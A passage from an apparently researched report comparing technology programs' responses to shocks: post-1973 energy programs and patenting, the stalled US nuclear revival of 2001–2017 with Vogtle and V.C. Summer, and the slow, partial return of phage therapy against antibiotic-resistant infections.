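| Brazilian ethanol | High for distilleries and cars, low for cane | Higher | Yes, compulsory blending | Strong | Reduced | Large market for blending, first flexible-fuel cars |
| US synthetic fuels and shale | Low, except at Great Plains | Higher | A few price guarantees | Weak | Ended | Almost nothing beyond Great Plains |
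| US solar and Californian wind | High for plants already built | Lower | For existing plants | Weak | Mostly ended | Old plants running, limited growth |

Sunk cost is the best guide to which installations kept operating. French reactors, Californian turbines and the Great Plains plant all stayed in use because their owners could not recover the construction cost by closing them. Colony stopped before most of its cost had been spent. But sunk cost is a poor guide to whether anyone will build more. California had far more wind capacity than Denmark in 1986, yet Denmark became the center of the industry.

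A low running cost also helps a technology survive, but it is not essential. Ethanol cost more than oil for years and survived because motorists had to buy it. Drivers and taxpayers paid for this, so a program's survival does not prove that it was worthwhile.

Two features match the national outcomes exactly, a strong domestic industry and continued public support after 1986. France, Denmark and Brazil had both, and the two American programs had neither. The cases cannot fully separate the effects of these features, because an established industry employs people who lobby for support, and support keeps the industry alive. Denmark offers a partial test, because it still had its manufacturers in 2003, but domestic installations nearly stopped once the government weakened the purchase terms. Public support therefore seems to have mattered more for growth than the industry's existence did. Support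 did not guarantee growth, however, since the French government remained committed to nuclear power but had little reason to order unneeded reactors.

Five cases are too few to establish a rule. Suppose three of the five programs share a feature that has nothing to do with survival. There are ten ways to choose three programs from five, so the chance that those three are the survivors is 1 in 10. With five such independent features, the chance that at least one matches the survivors perfectly is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. These programs are also famous and were picked with their outcomes already known. A different choice could easily change the pattern. South Africa, for example, kept making motor fuel from coal for decades, with heavy state support and under the threat of oil sanctions.

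Comparisons within a single program are better evidence because fewer other things differ. One example is Denmark before and after 2003. Another is Great Plains and Colony, which were part of the same American effort but differed in how much their owners had already spent.

### How prices affected invention

The shocks could also have had a lasting effect by turning inventors towards energy. Popp tested this with more than 40,000 American patents in 22 technologies that offer alternatives to fossil fuels or save energy. He left out nuclear power because changing attitudes to safety would have affected the results. In his draft, he counts successful applications from private American inventors by filing year.

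| Technology | 1972 | Peak | 1981 | 1986 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar energy, mainly heat collectors | 10 | 367 (1977) | 208 | 42 | 26 |
| Solar cells | 13 | 142 (1978) | 119 | 73 | 41 |
| Wind power | 7 | 39 (1978) | 37 | 11 | 6 |
| Liquid fuel from coal | 27 | 114 (1978) | 100 | 20 | 16 |
| Gas from coal | 16 | 53 (1978) | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Fuel cells | 33 | 74 (1982) | 54 | 72 | 60 |

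Inventors responded within a year or two of the first shock. Patenting in most of these technologies then peaked in 1977 or 1978, several years before energy prices did. Solar patents had already fallen by 43% in 1981, when oil was most expensive, and by 1986 they were almost 90% below their peak. Part of the later drop reflects a general decline in American patent applications, which reached a low in 1985. But total applications had more than recovered by 1990, while solar, wind and coal patents kept falling.

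To explain the early peak, Popp needed a measure of how much useful knowledge inventors had to work with. He used citations. Each patent lists earlier patents related to it, so if inventors often cite the patents of a particular year, those patents probably opened up further work. He adjusted the citation rates for the age of the patents, changes in citing habits and differences between fields. In simplified form, he then estimated

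ln(energy patents / all patents) = a + b₁ × ln(energy price) + b₂ × ln(last year's price) + c × ln(usefulness of existing knowledge) + other terms

where the other terms include federal research spending. Using the share of all patents removes changes that affect every field, such as a new patent law. In the draft, b₁ and b₂ add up to 0.587, so a price 10% higher for two years goes with about 6% more energy patents. The estimate for c is 0.259. Usefulness varied much more than prices did, however. In an average year its changes moved patenting by about 6.8%, and price changes moved it by 3.4%.

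For most technologies, the usefulness of new patents fell over time. Popp interprets this to mean that inventors took up the best opportunities first, then moved to other fields as returns declined. The early fall began under President Carter, when government support for energy research was at its highest, so politics does not explain it. The published version, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002), confirms that both prices and existing knowledge had strong effects.

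The draft also reports that patents on new sources of energy rose almost as soon as prices did, and that most of the effect disappeared the following year. Popp suggests that inventors were taking existing ideas "off the shelf" because they had finally become worth selling. This resembles Hicks's simpler response, the adoption of known methods. If he is right, part of the burst of patents in the 1970s reflects how many ideas had gone unused, and is weaker evidence of how fast high prices can produce new ones.

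### Why the studies disagree

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied air conditioners and water heaters sold in the United States and estimated how manufacturers' choices between purchase price, energy use and other features had changed. Innovation cut the combined cost of buying and running an air conditioner by half, and of a water heater by about a fifth. Energy prices affected the direction of innovation but not its overall rate. When energy prices rose, manufacturers found cheaper ways of making efficient models and changed which of the feasible models they offered.

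Between a quarter and a half of the improvement in products' average efficiency over two decades was associated with the rise in energy prices since 1973. Efficiency responded much more to prices once the law required energy labels, presumably because buyers could then see what a model would cost to run. Minimum efficiency standards also had a significant effect, and a sizable part of the improvement would apparently have happened anyway.

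These findings are compatible with Popp's because he measured the direction of invention, using the share of patents that went to energy. An economy can devote more of its invention to saving fuel even if the total amount of invention stays the same.

A third study is harder to reconcile with his. It covered patents from the United States, Japan and the major European countries between 1976 and 1997, and found no significant positive effect of energy prices. The share of energy patents rose slightly around the second shock, fell briefly, and then rose strongly until 1997, while energy became cheaper. The different period probably explains some of the disagreement. The study starts too late to include the jump after the first shock, and it covers many years in which concern about climate change may have encouraged inventors despite low prices.

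The results may also depend on how a study accounts for existing knowledge. The third study used government research spending to represent the supply of ideas. When Popp replaced his citation measure with a time trend, the estimated effect of prices on energy-saving patents became negative. Researchers who do not allow for the best ideas running out can therefore miss a real price effect. However, Popp's result depends on citations being a good measure of usefulness, and they are a noisy one.

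Expectations are another possible explanation. An invention takes years to repay its cost, so inventors should care more about the energy prices they expect than about today's. The third study found more energy patenting in Japan and Europe when taxes made up a larger share of energy prices. Inventors may have trusted a tax to last longer than an oil shock. The author called this interpretation tentative, and it is weakened by the fact that patenting followed a similar course in the United States without comparable taxes.

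Later research supports the idea that lasting price changes have more effect. Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years and found that 10% higher average energy prices over the previous five years were associated with 3.4% more green patents. The effect was larger with a longer delay between prices and patents. Dugoua and Gerarden's *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (2023) compared countries whose natural gas prices diverged, especially after shale gas made the fuel persistently cheap in North America. When gas became 10% more expensive, inventors already working on clean electricity produced about 5% more patented inventions. Newcomers contributed less to the response, and few inventors worked on both clean and fossil technologies. A field that loses its specialists when prices fall may therefore be slow to recover when prices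 rise again.

*Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies* (2012), which draws on about 73,000 patents, found that energy patenting stagnated worldwide from 1980 to 2000. This seems to conflict with the strong rise in the third study, but that study covered different technologies and countries and measured energy's share of all patents. The 2012 study also found that old knowledge stayed useful for a long time, so inventions from the 1970s could still help when interest returned.

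Energy-saving methods were invented and adopted at different times. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) estimates from data on whole sectors of the economy that energy-saving technology in the United States began to improve only after the mid-1980s, once oil was cheap again. By 2005 it had made energy use more than twice as effective as in 1978, in both goods and services. One likely reason for the delay is that firms adopt new methods when they replace buildings and machines, which can take decades. In Japan and Britain, the technology improved in the 1980s and then stalled, while in the Netherlands it got worse. The estimates depend heavily on how easily firms can replace energy with labor or capital, so the evidence for the American timing is suggestive at best.

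## The nuclear revival that failed, 2001–2017

When energy became expensive again in the 2000s, many governments and companies expected nuclear power to return. American utilities had not ordered a reactor since 1978 and had canceled every order placed after 1973. By March 2007, however, companies had announced plans to seek licenses for 34 new reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Nuclear Power*. Only two of those reactors have produced electricity.

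### Why utilities wanted reactors again

The main reason was the rising price of natural gas. Most new American power plants since the late 1980s had burned gas, because until 2003 power companies generally paid less than $4.50 per thousand cubic feet in 2000 dollars. By 2007 and 2008 it cost more in real terms than ever before. *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis, 2011) also cites a widespread belief that Congress would soon limit carbon emissions, which would have made power from coal and gas more expensive. Utilities expected electricity use to keep growing. *The Future of Nuclear Power After Fukushima* (Joskow and Parsons, 2012) reports that Europeans worried about depending on Russian gas and that fast-growing economies such as China and India needed more power.

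In 2005 Congress raised the benefit further with the Energy Policy Act, which gave new reactors a tax credit of 1.8 cents per kWh for eight years, limited to 6,000 MW of capacity, or about five reactors. The government could also guarantee loans for up to 80% of a project's cost and compensate the first six reactors for regulatory delays. NRG Energy applied to build two reactors in Texas, and its chief executive, David Crane, called the subsidies "the whole reason we started down this path" in The Washington Post's *Nuclear Power Primed for Comeback*.

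The Congressional Research Service estimated that a reactor begun in 2015 would produce electricity for 5.6 cents per kWh over its life, compared with 4.6 cents for a gas plant. The tax credit would lower the reactor's cost to between 4.2 and 4.7 cents. Without the credit, a reactor could compete only if gas stayed above about $6.65 per million Btu. The service based these figures on a construction cost of $1,913 per kW.

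### From 28 applications to two reactors

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC by the Numbers* shows how many projects reached the licensing stage. The commission had combined the construction and operating licenses so that a finished plant would no longer have to wait for a second license.

| Stage | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Companies applied for a license, 2007–2009 | 28 |
| NRC issued a license | 14 |
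| Construction began | 4 |
| Reactor entered service | 2 |

Applications were a poor guide to how many reactors companies meant to build, because applying cost a small fraction of the price of a plant and let a company decide later whether to build. Companies also had a reason to apply early, since a reactor qualified automatically for the tax credit only if its owner applied by the end of 2008. The filing dates in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors* show that 17 of the 18 applications, covering 26 reactors, met that deadline. If companies had built all 26, each reactor would have received the credit on less than a fifth of its output.

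The projects that went ahead shifted much of the risk to taxpayers or customers. Joskow and Parsons found that every American project still attracting substantial investment in early 2012 expected a federal loan guarantee, was in a state where utilities could recover construction costs through customers' bills, or both. Construction began at two sites, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, both in states that allowed this cost recovery. In states with competitive power markets, an owner would have borne the risk of changing natural gas prices for decades.

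The new European projects, Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France, had started earlier, in 2005 and 2007.

| Project | Planned cost | Later cost | Planned opening | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | $14 billion | about $35 billion | 2016 and 2017 | Opened July 2023 and April 2024 |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3 | $9.8 billion | about $25 billion, forecast in 2017 | 2017 and 2018 | Abandoned July 2017 |
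| Olkiluoto 3 | $2,800 per kW | about double by 2011 | 2009 | Regular operation from 2023 |
| Flamanville 3 | $2,900 per kW | 50% higher by 2011 | 2011 | Connected to the grid December 2024 |

Estimates of Vogtle's final cost vary. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024) puts it at more than $30 billion. An Associated Press calculation in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* puts the owners' cost at $31 billion, or nearly $35 billion including what the original contractor, Westinghouse, paid to leave the project. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* gives $36.8 billion.

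Westinghouse had agreed to build both American plants at largely fixed prices, and the losses drove it into bankruptcy in March 2017, leaving the utilities responsible for the overruns. At V.C. Summer, they had spent over $9 billion and the reactors were about 64% complete, according to Power Magazine's *SCANA, Santee Cooper Abandon V.C. Summer AP1000 Nuclear Units, Citing High Costs*. Figures reported by ENR imply a final cost of roughly $25 billion. The owners stopped work on July 31, leaving two partly built reactors that other companies have since proposed to complete. They blamed costs, delays, the bankruptcy and falling demand for electricity, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *South Carolina utilities stop construction of new nuclear reactors* (2017).

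Vogtle's owners continued construction, with a new cost estimate of $17.1 billion excluding financing. Monitors working for the state regulator's staff reviewed that decision in the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023) and concluded that a gas plant would have been much cheaper over its whole life. The argument for continuing compared only the remaining cost of the reactors with the full cost of a new gas plant. This comparison was right to ignore money already spent, but it depended on a realistic estimate of the remaining cost. The monitors thought that the opening dates approved in 2018 had never been achievable, and that poor management after that added roughly $4 billion.

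### How the need faded

Gas prices fell sharply in 2009, as drillers learned to extract gas cheaply from shale. The bill to limit carbon emissions stalled in the Senate, and the recession slowed the growth of electricity use. By 2011 the Department of Energy expected gas to stay below $5 per thousand cubic feet until 2022. According to Davis, the chairman of one large American nuclear company had said in 2010 that the company would not start building reactors until gas cost more than twice as much and carbon emissions cost $25 a ton.

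Several companies gave up on new reactors before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Entergy suspended its plans for Grand Gulf in Mississippi and River Bend in Louisiana in early 2009, and AmerenUE stopped work on its Callaway project in Missouri a few months later. In 2010 Exelon dropped its license application for two reactors in Victoria County, Texas. That October Constellation pulled out of Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, because it considered the government's fee for a loan guarantee too high. These decisions affected six of the 28 reactors. Official dates can make the collapse look later than it was, because the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications* lists Callaway's withdrawal in October 2015 and River Bend's in June 2016.

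### What Fukushima changed

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then disabled the emergency generators. The water reached 49 feet, but the plant's designers had allowed for only about 33. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

The reaction was strongest in Germany, which had decided the year before to let its 17 reactors run longer. Within days the government ordered the oldest to shut down. In June parliament passed a law that kept eight closed and required the other nine to close by 2022, a deadline a later government extended by a few months. Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors, although its nuclear regulator had found no new safety problems in light of the accident. In Japan, only about 10 of the 50 remaining reactors were running by early 2012, and local opposition was delaying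 the restart of others.

In the terms used earlier, W rose steeply in these countries. The accident showed that experienced engineers and regulators in a rich country could badly underestimate a danger, though it revealed little about the particular hazards of German plants, which faced little threat from tsunamis. Opponents of nuclear power had long argued that experts could make such mistakes. The German extension had gone ahead without settling that objection, and it lasted less than a year.

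Fukushima had much less effect in the United States. A Gallup poll in May 2011 found that opinion on the safety of nuclear plants had not changed much since 2001, and the NRC licensed Vogtle in February 2012. The accident helped end NRG's project in Texas because TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was one of NRG's partners, though Joskow and Parsons thought the project was very uncertain anyway. China cut its 2020 target for nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to about 90 GW and continued building 26 reactors.

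### Why the reactors cost so much

The European projects were in trouble well before Fukushima. At Olkiluoto, inspectors found the concrete foundation too porous. At Flamanville, they found cracks in the foundation and steel reinforcement in the wrong places. Davis reports that critics blamed managers at both sites for hiring inexperienced contractors and supervising them poorly. EDF eventually put the construction cost of Flamanville 3 at €13.2 billion in 2015 euros, about four times the original estimate.

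Vogtle and V.C. Summer used the AP1000, a new Westinghouse design. In 2006 its promoters expected construction to take 42 months from the first structural concrete to commercial operation, but Vogtle 3 took 124. Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, trace the overruns to two causes. The new design was still incomplete when work began, and Vogtle's owners had to request more than 180 amendments to their license. The United States had also lost its suppliers and skilled workers during the long gap in nuclear construction. Factories delivered faulty modules, and crews had to redo work.

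The stall had therefore made it more expensive to start building again. An industry that has stopped building has a restart cost, R, just as an idle plant does, and the companies that build first pay most of it. Congress had expected this to some extent. The president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, told senators in 2004 that costs would fall by 20% to 30% after the first few plants, and the subsidies of 2005 partly reflected that promise. But American applicants chose designs from five different manufacturers, and almost all of them later dropped their plans to build.

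Past construction also gave reason to doubt the promise. According to MIT News, an MIT team studied 50 years of American nuclear construction and found that later plants based on an existing design had cost more than the first.

China built four AP1000s at about the same time, and they were late too. Sanmen 1 took 113 months, and the final cost of the two reactors at Sanmen was about 50% above the 2008 estimate. But China needed the electricity, and its government kept ordering reactors. In the next series, the average time from first concrete to each construction milestone was 48% shorter. Most of those reactors were still unfinished when Spangler and colleagues made the comparison, and Chinese conditions differ from American ones in many ways. Even so, the Chinese builders could use what they had learned, which the American builders couldn't do because they had no next project.

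### How much each cause explains

Estimates of the lifetime cost of electricity, in cents per kWh, show how the economic case changed. They use different assumptions and different years' dollars, so the gaps are more informative than the levels. Davis took the 2009 estimate from an MIT study and then updated it.

| Estimate | Reactor | Gas plant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, 2007 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
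| MIT, 2009 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Davis's update, 2011 | more than 10 | just above 5 | about 5 |

The cost gap between nuclear and gas power widened from 2009 to 2011, about half because of higher expected construction costs and half because of cheaper gas. But reactors were already uncompetitive in 2009, when the gap exceeded the tax credit's value, which the Congressional Research Service estimated at 0.9 to 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A carbon price would not have rescued many projects either. By Davis's figures, $25 a ton adds about 1 cent to the cost of gas power, so closing the 2011 gap would have taken about $125 a ton.

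Construction estimates had also risen while gas was still expensive. In September 2008 the company planning reactors at Turkey Point, in Florida, told state regulators that they would cost $8,200 per kW, according to an anti-nuclear group's press release carried by Common Dreams (2010). That figure may include financing, which the previous year's figure of $1,913 did not, but financing could explain only part of the difference.

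Cost was therefore the more basic problem in the United States, and it became decisive as the need for new reactors faded. Cost and fading need together explain most of the 24 reactors that nobody started building. The failure to build on budget explains most of what happened at V.C. Summer, although the owners might have continued if demand had been growing. Olkiluoto and Flamanville are the clearest evidence that construction was a separate problem, since both fell behind schedule before Fukushima, in countries without cheap shale gas. Fukushima was decisive in Germany and Switzerland, and in Japan it idled most of the existing reactors.

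Existing American reactors benefited much more from the same need. Their output rose from about 65% of the maximum in the mid-1980s to 89.8% by 2006, while their running costs fell by about half. By the time of Fukushima, the NRC had extended the licenses of 71 reactors by 20 years. In 2007 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, restarted Browns Ferry 1, a reactor of about 1,100 MW that had been idle since 1985, after spending about $1.8 billion on it. The authority also resumed work on Watts Bar 2, which it had begun in 1972 and later suspended, and opened it in 2016.

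## Antibiotic resistance and the return of phage therapy, 1917–2026

Phage therapy uses bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells. Some Western doctors have returned to it as bacteria have become resistant to the antibiotics that displaced it. Phage therapy has come back slowly as this need has grown over decades, whereas the 1973 oil embargo came suddenly and the demand for new reactors faded after 2008.

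### How phages kill bacteria

A phage attaches to a bacterium and injects its DNA. The bacterium then makes new phages until it bursts and releases them, and these can infect nearby bacteria, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

Phages can attach only to particular structures on a bacterium's surface. On many bacteria these are molecules in the outer membrane, hair-like growths, or the capsule around the cell (Vermeulen 2024, *Bacteriophage–Host Interactions and the Therapeutic Potential of Bacteriophages*). Strains of the same species differ in these structures, so a phage that cures one patient may do nothing for another with the same disease. A mutation that alters the structure can also make a bacterium resistant to the phage.

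The match between a phage and the bacteria it can treat can be very narrow. In *Personalized bacteriophage therapy outcomes for 100 consecutive cases*, Pirnay, Djebara and colleagues (2024) describe a phage that researchers made more effective by growing the phage repeatedly on one patient's *Staphylococcus epidermidis*. The original phage had moderate activity against 3 of 16 strains of that species. The improved version was active enough to treat the patient's strain, but none of the others.

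Laboratories usually test phages on a sample of the patient's bacteria before treatment. But many antibiotics act on a range of species, so doctors can often start them before they know which strain is causing the infection.

### Why phage therapy stalled in the West

Félix d'Hérelle, a microbiologist working in Paris, described phages in 1917 and first used them on patients in 1919. Other doctors soon tried them, but the early studies did not randomize patients, use standard products or blind assessors to treatment, according to *Bacteriophage-Based Therapeutic, Diagnostic, and Biocontrol Platforms*. Nobody could therefore say with confidence how well phages worked.

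Wartime research had made penicillin cheap and plentiful, which gave doctors an alternative that needed no matching. Anton Peleg, who directs infectious disease care at a Melbourne hospital, said that phages were "effectively cast aside with the introduction of antibiotics" (Labmate Online, *Melbourne Monash researchers pioneer personalised phage therapy for patients*). Antibiotics sharply reduced B, the benefit of having phages, and the main objection to phages, weak evidence, remained.

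In Georgia, then part of the Soviet Union, antibiotics were harder to obtain and phage therapy had state support. The microbiologist George Eliava founded an institute in Tbilisi in 1923 that still makes phages, and Soviet ministries issued instructions for using them. Doctors in Poland also kept using phages. But *Phage therapy against antimicrobial resistance, design of the first clinical study phagoburn* (2016) noted that this long experience did not include a randomized controlled trial.

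Georgian doctors still treat patients this way. *An Alternative Approach Against Resistent Infections* (Kutateladze, 2026) describes a man with cystic fibrosis who received two ready-made phage mixtures and phages developed for his own bacteria. The main bacterium disappeared from his sputum samples. One successful case is weak evidence of how often the treatment works, but Georgia's experience has helped doctors elsewhere resume phage therapy. Belgian doctors based their treatment plans on advice from the Eliava Institute and on the old Soviet instructions.

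### A slow need that pays developers badly

Resistant infections killed an estimated 1.14 million people in 2021 and could kill more than 39 million by 2050, according to Lancet figures that Leprince cites in *The promise of phages in the fight against antibiotic resistance* (2025). These totals are uncertain; Pirnay and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 1.27 million deaths for 2019.

If the 39 million deaths cover the years from 2025 to 2050, annual deaths would have to grow by less than 2% a year from their 2021 level to reach that total. Resistance kills far more people than many emergencies do, but the death toll changes little from year to year, and governments are never forced to act at a particular moment.

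Companies also earn little from meeting this need. Doctors keep a new antibacterial drug in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, and most patients who get it take it for only a few weeks. The American company Achaogen won US approval for an antibiotic against resistant infections in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. For a developer, B is the revenue it expects, which can be small even when a drug saves many lives. A phage that works for only a few patients has an even smaller market.

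Governments can partly correct this. Since 2022 the National Health Service in England has paid a fixed yearly fee for two antibiotics, regardless of how much hospitals use them. Like Microsoft's contract for the output of Three Mile Island, the fee gives the seller an income that does not depend on the market.

### The Patterson case

The best-known Western patient was Tom Patterson, a 68-year-old American with diabetes whom doctors in San Diego treated in 2016. A resistant strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* had infected his inflamed pancreas. His condition worsened for more than four months despite antibiotics and drainage, and his organs began to fail. Researchers from the US Navy and Texas A&M University then found nine phages that killed the strain, according to *Phage Therapy Enhanced by Using Engineered Bacteriophages*.

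*Phage cocktails* describes how doctors gave Patterson phages through a catheter in his abdomen every 6 to 12 hours for 18 weeks, and also into his bloodstream. The bacteria became resistant to two of the phage mixtures, so researchers used the resistant bacteria to choose a third. *Resistance Development to Bacteriophages Occurring during Bacteriophage Therapy* reports that the resistant bacteria had become easier to kill with antibiotics. Patterson recovered.

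His doctors relied on compassionate use, under which a regulator lets a seriously ill patient receive an unapproved treatment when the approved ones have failed. Compassionate use covers one patient at a time, whereas the emergency use authorization used during the COVID-19 pandemic could cover a whole population.

The timing of Patterson's recovery suggests that the phages helped, but he was also taking antibiotics, and doctors are more likely to publish successes than failures. The case does show how quickly bacteria can adapt. *Towards modeling phage therapy* (Perelson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a successful treatment with several phage mixtures. In the model, success depended on how resistant the bacteria were at the start and on the variety and timing of the phages, which favors giving a diverse set of phages from the first day.

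### PhagoBurn

In 2013 the European Commission funded PhagoBurn, a randomized trial in patients with infected burns. Researchers isolated phages from sewage and combined 12 of them against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of such infections. They gave 27 patients either this mixture or a standard silver cream and measured how long it took to reduce the bacteria on the wound by a set amount. The median was 144 hours with phages and 47 hours with the cream, according to *Bacteriophages as Alternatives to Antibiotics in Clinical Care*. The researchers stopped the trial early because the phages were not working well enough.

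But the phages had decayed in storage. *Phage Therapy in the 21st Century* reports that patients received an estimated 10 to 100 phages per milliliter instead of the intended million, so the dose was at least 10,000 times too weak. *Towards Inhaled Phage Therapy in Western Europe* adds that making 12 phages took twice as long as planned, which left less time to recruit patients, and that the patients who got phages were older and had more bacteria at the start than the other patients.

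PhagoBurn is therefore poor evidence on whether a proper dose works, though it does provide better evidence that a mixture of 12 phages is hard to make and store.

### Made-to-order phages in Belgium

European law generally requires a medicine to have marketing approval, which requires evidence from clinical trials. It exempts magistral preparations, which a pharmacy makes for one patient on a doctor's prescription. Fuerst-Wilmes, Respondek and colleagues of Germany's medicines regulator explain in *Regulation of phage therapy medicinal products* (2025) that these preparations are easier to change when bacteria become resistant. But only a few patients can get them, usually as a last resort.

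Belgium has made the most systematic use of this exemption. The Queen Astrid Military Hospital in Brussels has treated patients with phages since 2007, according to *Bacteriophages for Chronic Wound Treatment*. The hospital first relied on the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of medical ethics that allows unproven treatments when proven ones have failed. Belgium later added the made-to-order route. The hospital produces phages to a published national specification, and Sciensano, the public health institute, tests each batch for strength and contamination and checks the phage's genome for genes that could make bacteria more dangerous or resistant. The hospital can immediately supply a phage that has already passed these tests, but producing and testing a new one takes about three weeks on average.

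Pirnay and colleagues reported on the Belgian group's first 100 consecutive patients, treated in 12 countries between 2008 and April 2022. Including every patient avoided the usual bias toward successful cases. Doctors reported improvement in 88 of 114 infections (77%), and the targeted bacteria disappeared in 65 of the 106 with follow-up tests (61%). They suspected that phages caused seven side effects, none of them serious.

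The study had no control group, so it cannot show how many patients would have recovered without phages. The treating doctors judged the outcomes, and patients also took antibiotics for 69% of the infections. Most patients had already failed to recover on antibiotics, which makes it less likely that they would have improved without phages, but some might have.

The paper's counts for 92 patients imply that the bacteria disappeared in 40 of the 57 who took antibiotics with the phages and in 15 of the 35 who took phages without them. Either the two treatments reinforce each other or the antibiotics themselves caused much of the effect. Laboratory tests support the first explanation, because the combination was more effective in 9 of the 10 patients' samples tested. Bacteria became resistant to the phages in 7 of 16 patients, and 5 of 13 developed an immune reaction that disabled the phages,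 although several of these patients still recovered.

### Controlled trials in 2025 and 2026

Controlled trials before 2025 had mixed results. In a trial of 24 patients with chronic ear infections, bacteria declined faster with phages than with a placebo, according to *Phage Therapy*. *Phage as a prospective arsenal against superbugs* reports that in a urology trial, phages did no better than rinsing the bladder with a placebo.

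Two companies, Armata in the United States and BiomX in Israel, have since published the most important results. Armata's diSArm trial tested AP-SA02, a fixed mixture of phages, in patients with complicated bloodstream infections of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Patients received the phages or a placebo every six hours for five days, in addition to the best available antibiotics. BiomX tested BX211 in patients with diabetic foot ulcers and infected bone, and BX004 in patients with cystic fibrosis. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if phages had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

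| Product | Patients on phages and placebo | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-SA02 | 29 and 13 | Response by day 12: 88% against 58% | 0.047 |
| AP-SA02 | 29 and 13 | Failure or relapse by the end: none against about 25% | about 0.02 |
| BX211 | 26 and 15 | Greater reduction in ulcer area, week 12 | 0.046 |
| BX211 | 26 and 15 | Greater reduction in ulcer area, week 13 | 0.052 |
| BX211 | 26 and 15 | Greater reduction in ulcer depth, week 13 | 0.048 |
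| BX004, early trial | 21 and 10 | Bacteria cleared after 10 days: 3 patients against none | not reported |

The day-12 result of diSArm is weaker than it looks. In *A Phase 2a Randomized, Double-Blind, Controlled Trial of the Efficacy and Safety*, Miller, Kolar and colleagues (2026) based it on 24 patients who received phages and 12 who did not, fewer than the trial had enrolled. A chi-squared test on their counts reproduces the p-value of 0.047, but that test is unreliable for such small groups, and an exact test gives about 0.09. An independent committee that did not know who had received phages put the response rate in the phage group at 83% rather than 88%. With the committee's figure, the difference between the two groups is not significant on either test.

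The later result is more convincing because no patient on phages failed treatment or relapsed and the committee agreed. diSArm is the best evidence so far that adding phages to antibiotics helps, but the later result depends on about three people in the placebo group, so a few different outcomes could have changed the conclusion.

The BX211 results all point in the same direction, but most have p-values close to the 0.05 threshold. Fierce Biotech's *BiomX's bacteria-killing virus reduces diabetic bone ulcers in midstage test* lists several measures at several dates, and the more comparisons a trial makes, the more likely some are to pass that threshold by chance. The early BX004 result, from OINDPnews' *BiomX says it plans to move forward with development of BX004* (2023), is weaker. Only three patients cleared the bacteria, all of them in the larger group, and there would be about a 30%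 chance of that even if phages had no effect.

BiomX began a larger trial of BX004, for up to 63 patients, but ended it in late 2025. Bryson's *Safety concerns halt BX004 phage therapy trial for CF infection* reports that the company had found an unexpectedly high rate of side effects and could not afford to test a different dose. Its main subsidiary started insolvency proceedings that December, as Fierce Biotech reported in *Phage-focused BiomX resets after adverse events derail pipeline*. By June 2026 BiomX had abandoned its phage programs, including BX211, and become a defense and security company, according to Quartr's *BiomX (PHGE) Registration filing summary* (2026).

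### New guidance from regulators

An approved medicine normally has a fixed composition, so a company may need a new approval to replace a phage that bacteria have become resistant to. Yet being able to adapt the mixture of phages is one of the main attractions of the treatment.

European authorities have begun to adapt their rules to phages. In January 2025 the European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, introduced its first chapter on phages, covering both standard and made-to-order products. The European Medicines Agency has drafted guidance on how companies should make phages and check their quality. The European Commission's proposed reform would let regulators approve a product with a fixed part and a variable part, so that a company could change some of the phages without restarting the approval process.

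Even with these changes, developers must still show that a standard product works. In September 2026 an international group that included staff from regulatory agencies published more than 60 recommendations for personalized treatment. It advised doctors to consider phages case by case when established treatments fail or are unsuitable, but not as a standard treatment, because controlled trials have not yet sufficiently shown that phages work, according to idw's *Common standards for the use of phages against hard-to-treat infections* (2026). China introduced a filing system for phage therapy in May 2026 but still has no clear route to approval, The Microbiologist reported.

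### Why the revival is only partial

No phage medicine had full marketing approval in the United States or the European Union by November 2026. The country of Georgia sells ready-made phage mixtures, but Western regulators would want stronger trials. Elsewhere, phage therapy has partially revived, mostly for trial participants and patients who have run out of other options.

Some of the obstacles are scientific. Bacteria become resistant, the immune system can disable phages, and nobody has settled the best dose. Matching phages to bacteria is a bigger problem for some species than for others. Armata Pharmaceuticals' *Staphylococcus aureus Phage Product Candidate* reports that AP-SA02 was active against about 95% of the *S. aureus* samples the company tested, so a fixed product may be practical for that species. The most serious scientific gap is that no large trial has shown that phages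 improve recovery.

The rules for standard medicines are an obstacle for hospitals. Pirnay and colleagues say they could not have supplied their 100 patients under the full manufacturing and licensing requirements. But more flexible rules are not enough. Belgium has them, yet the Belgian group treated about seven patients a year and turned down most requests. The hospital examined 260 requests from 2013 to 2018 in detail.

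| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The hospital had no phages for the species | 124 |
| The applicant did not supply further information | 70 |
| Another treatment seemed better | 46 |
| The available phages did not kill the patient's strain | 5 |
| The patient received phages | 15 |

Nearly half of the requests failed because the hospital's collection was too small. A larger collection would cost money, and the hospital did not charge for its phages.

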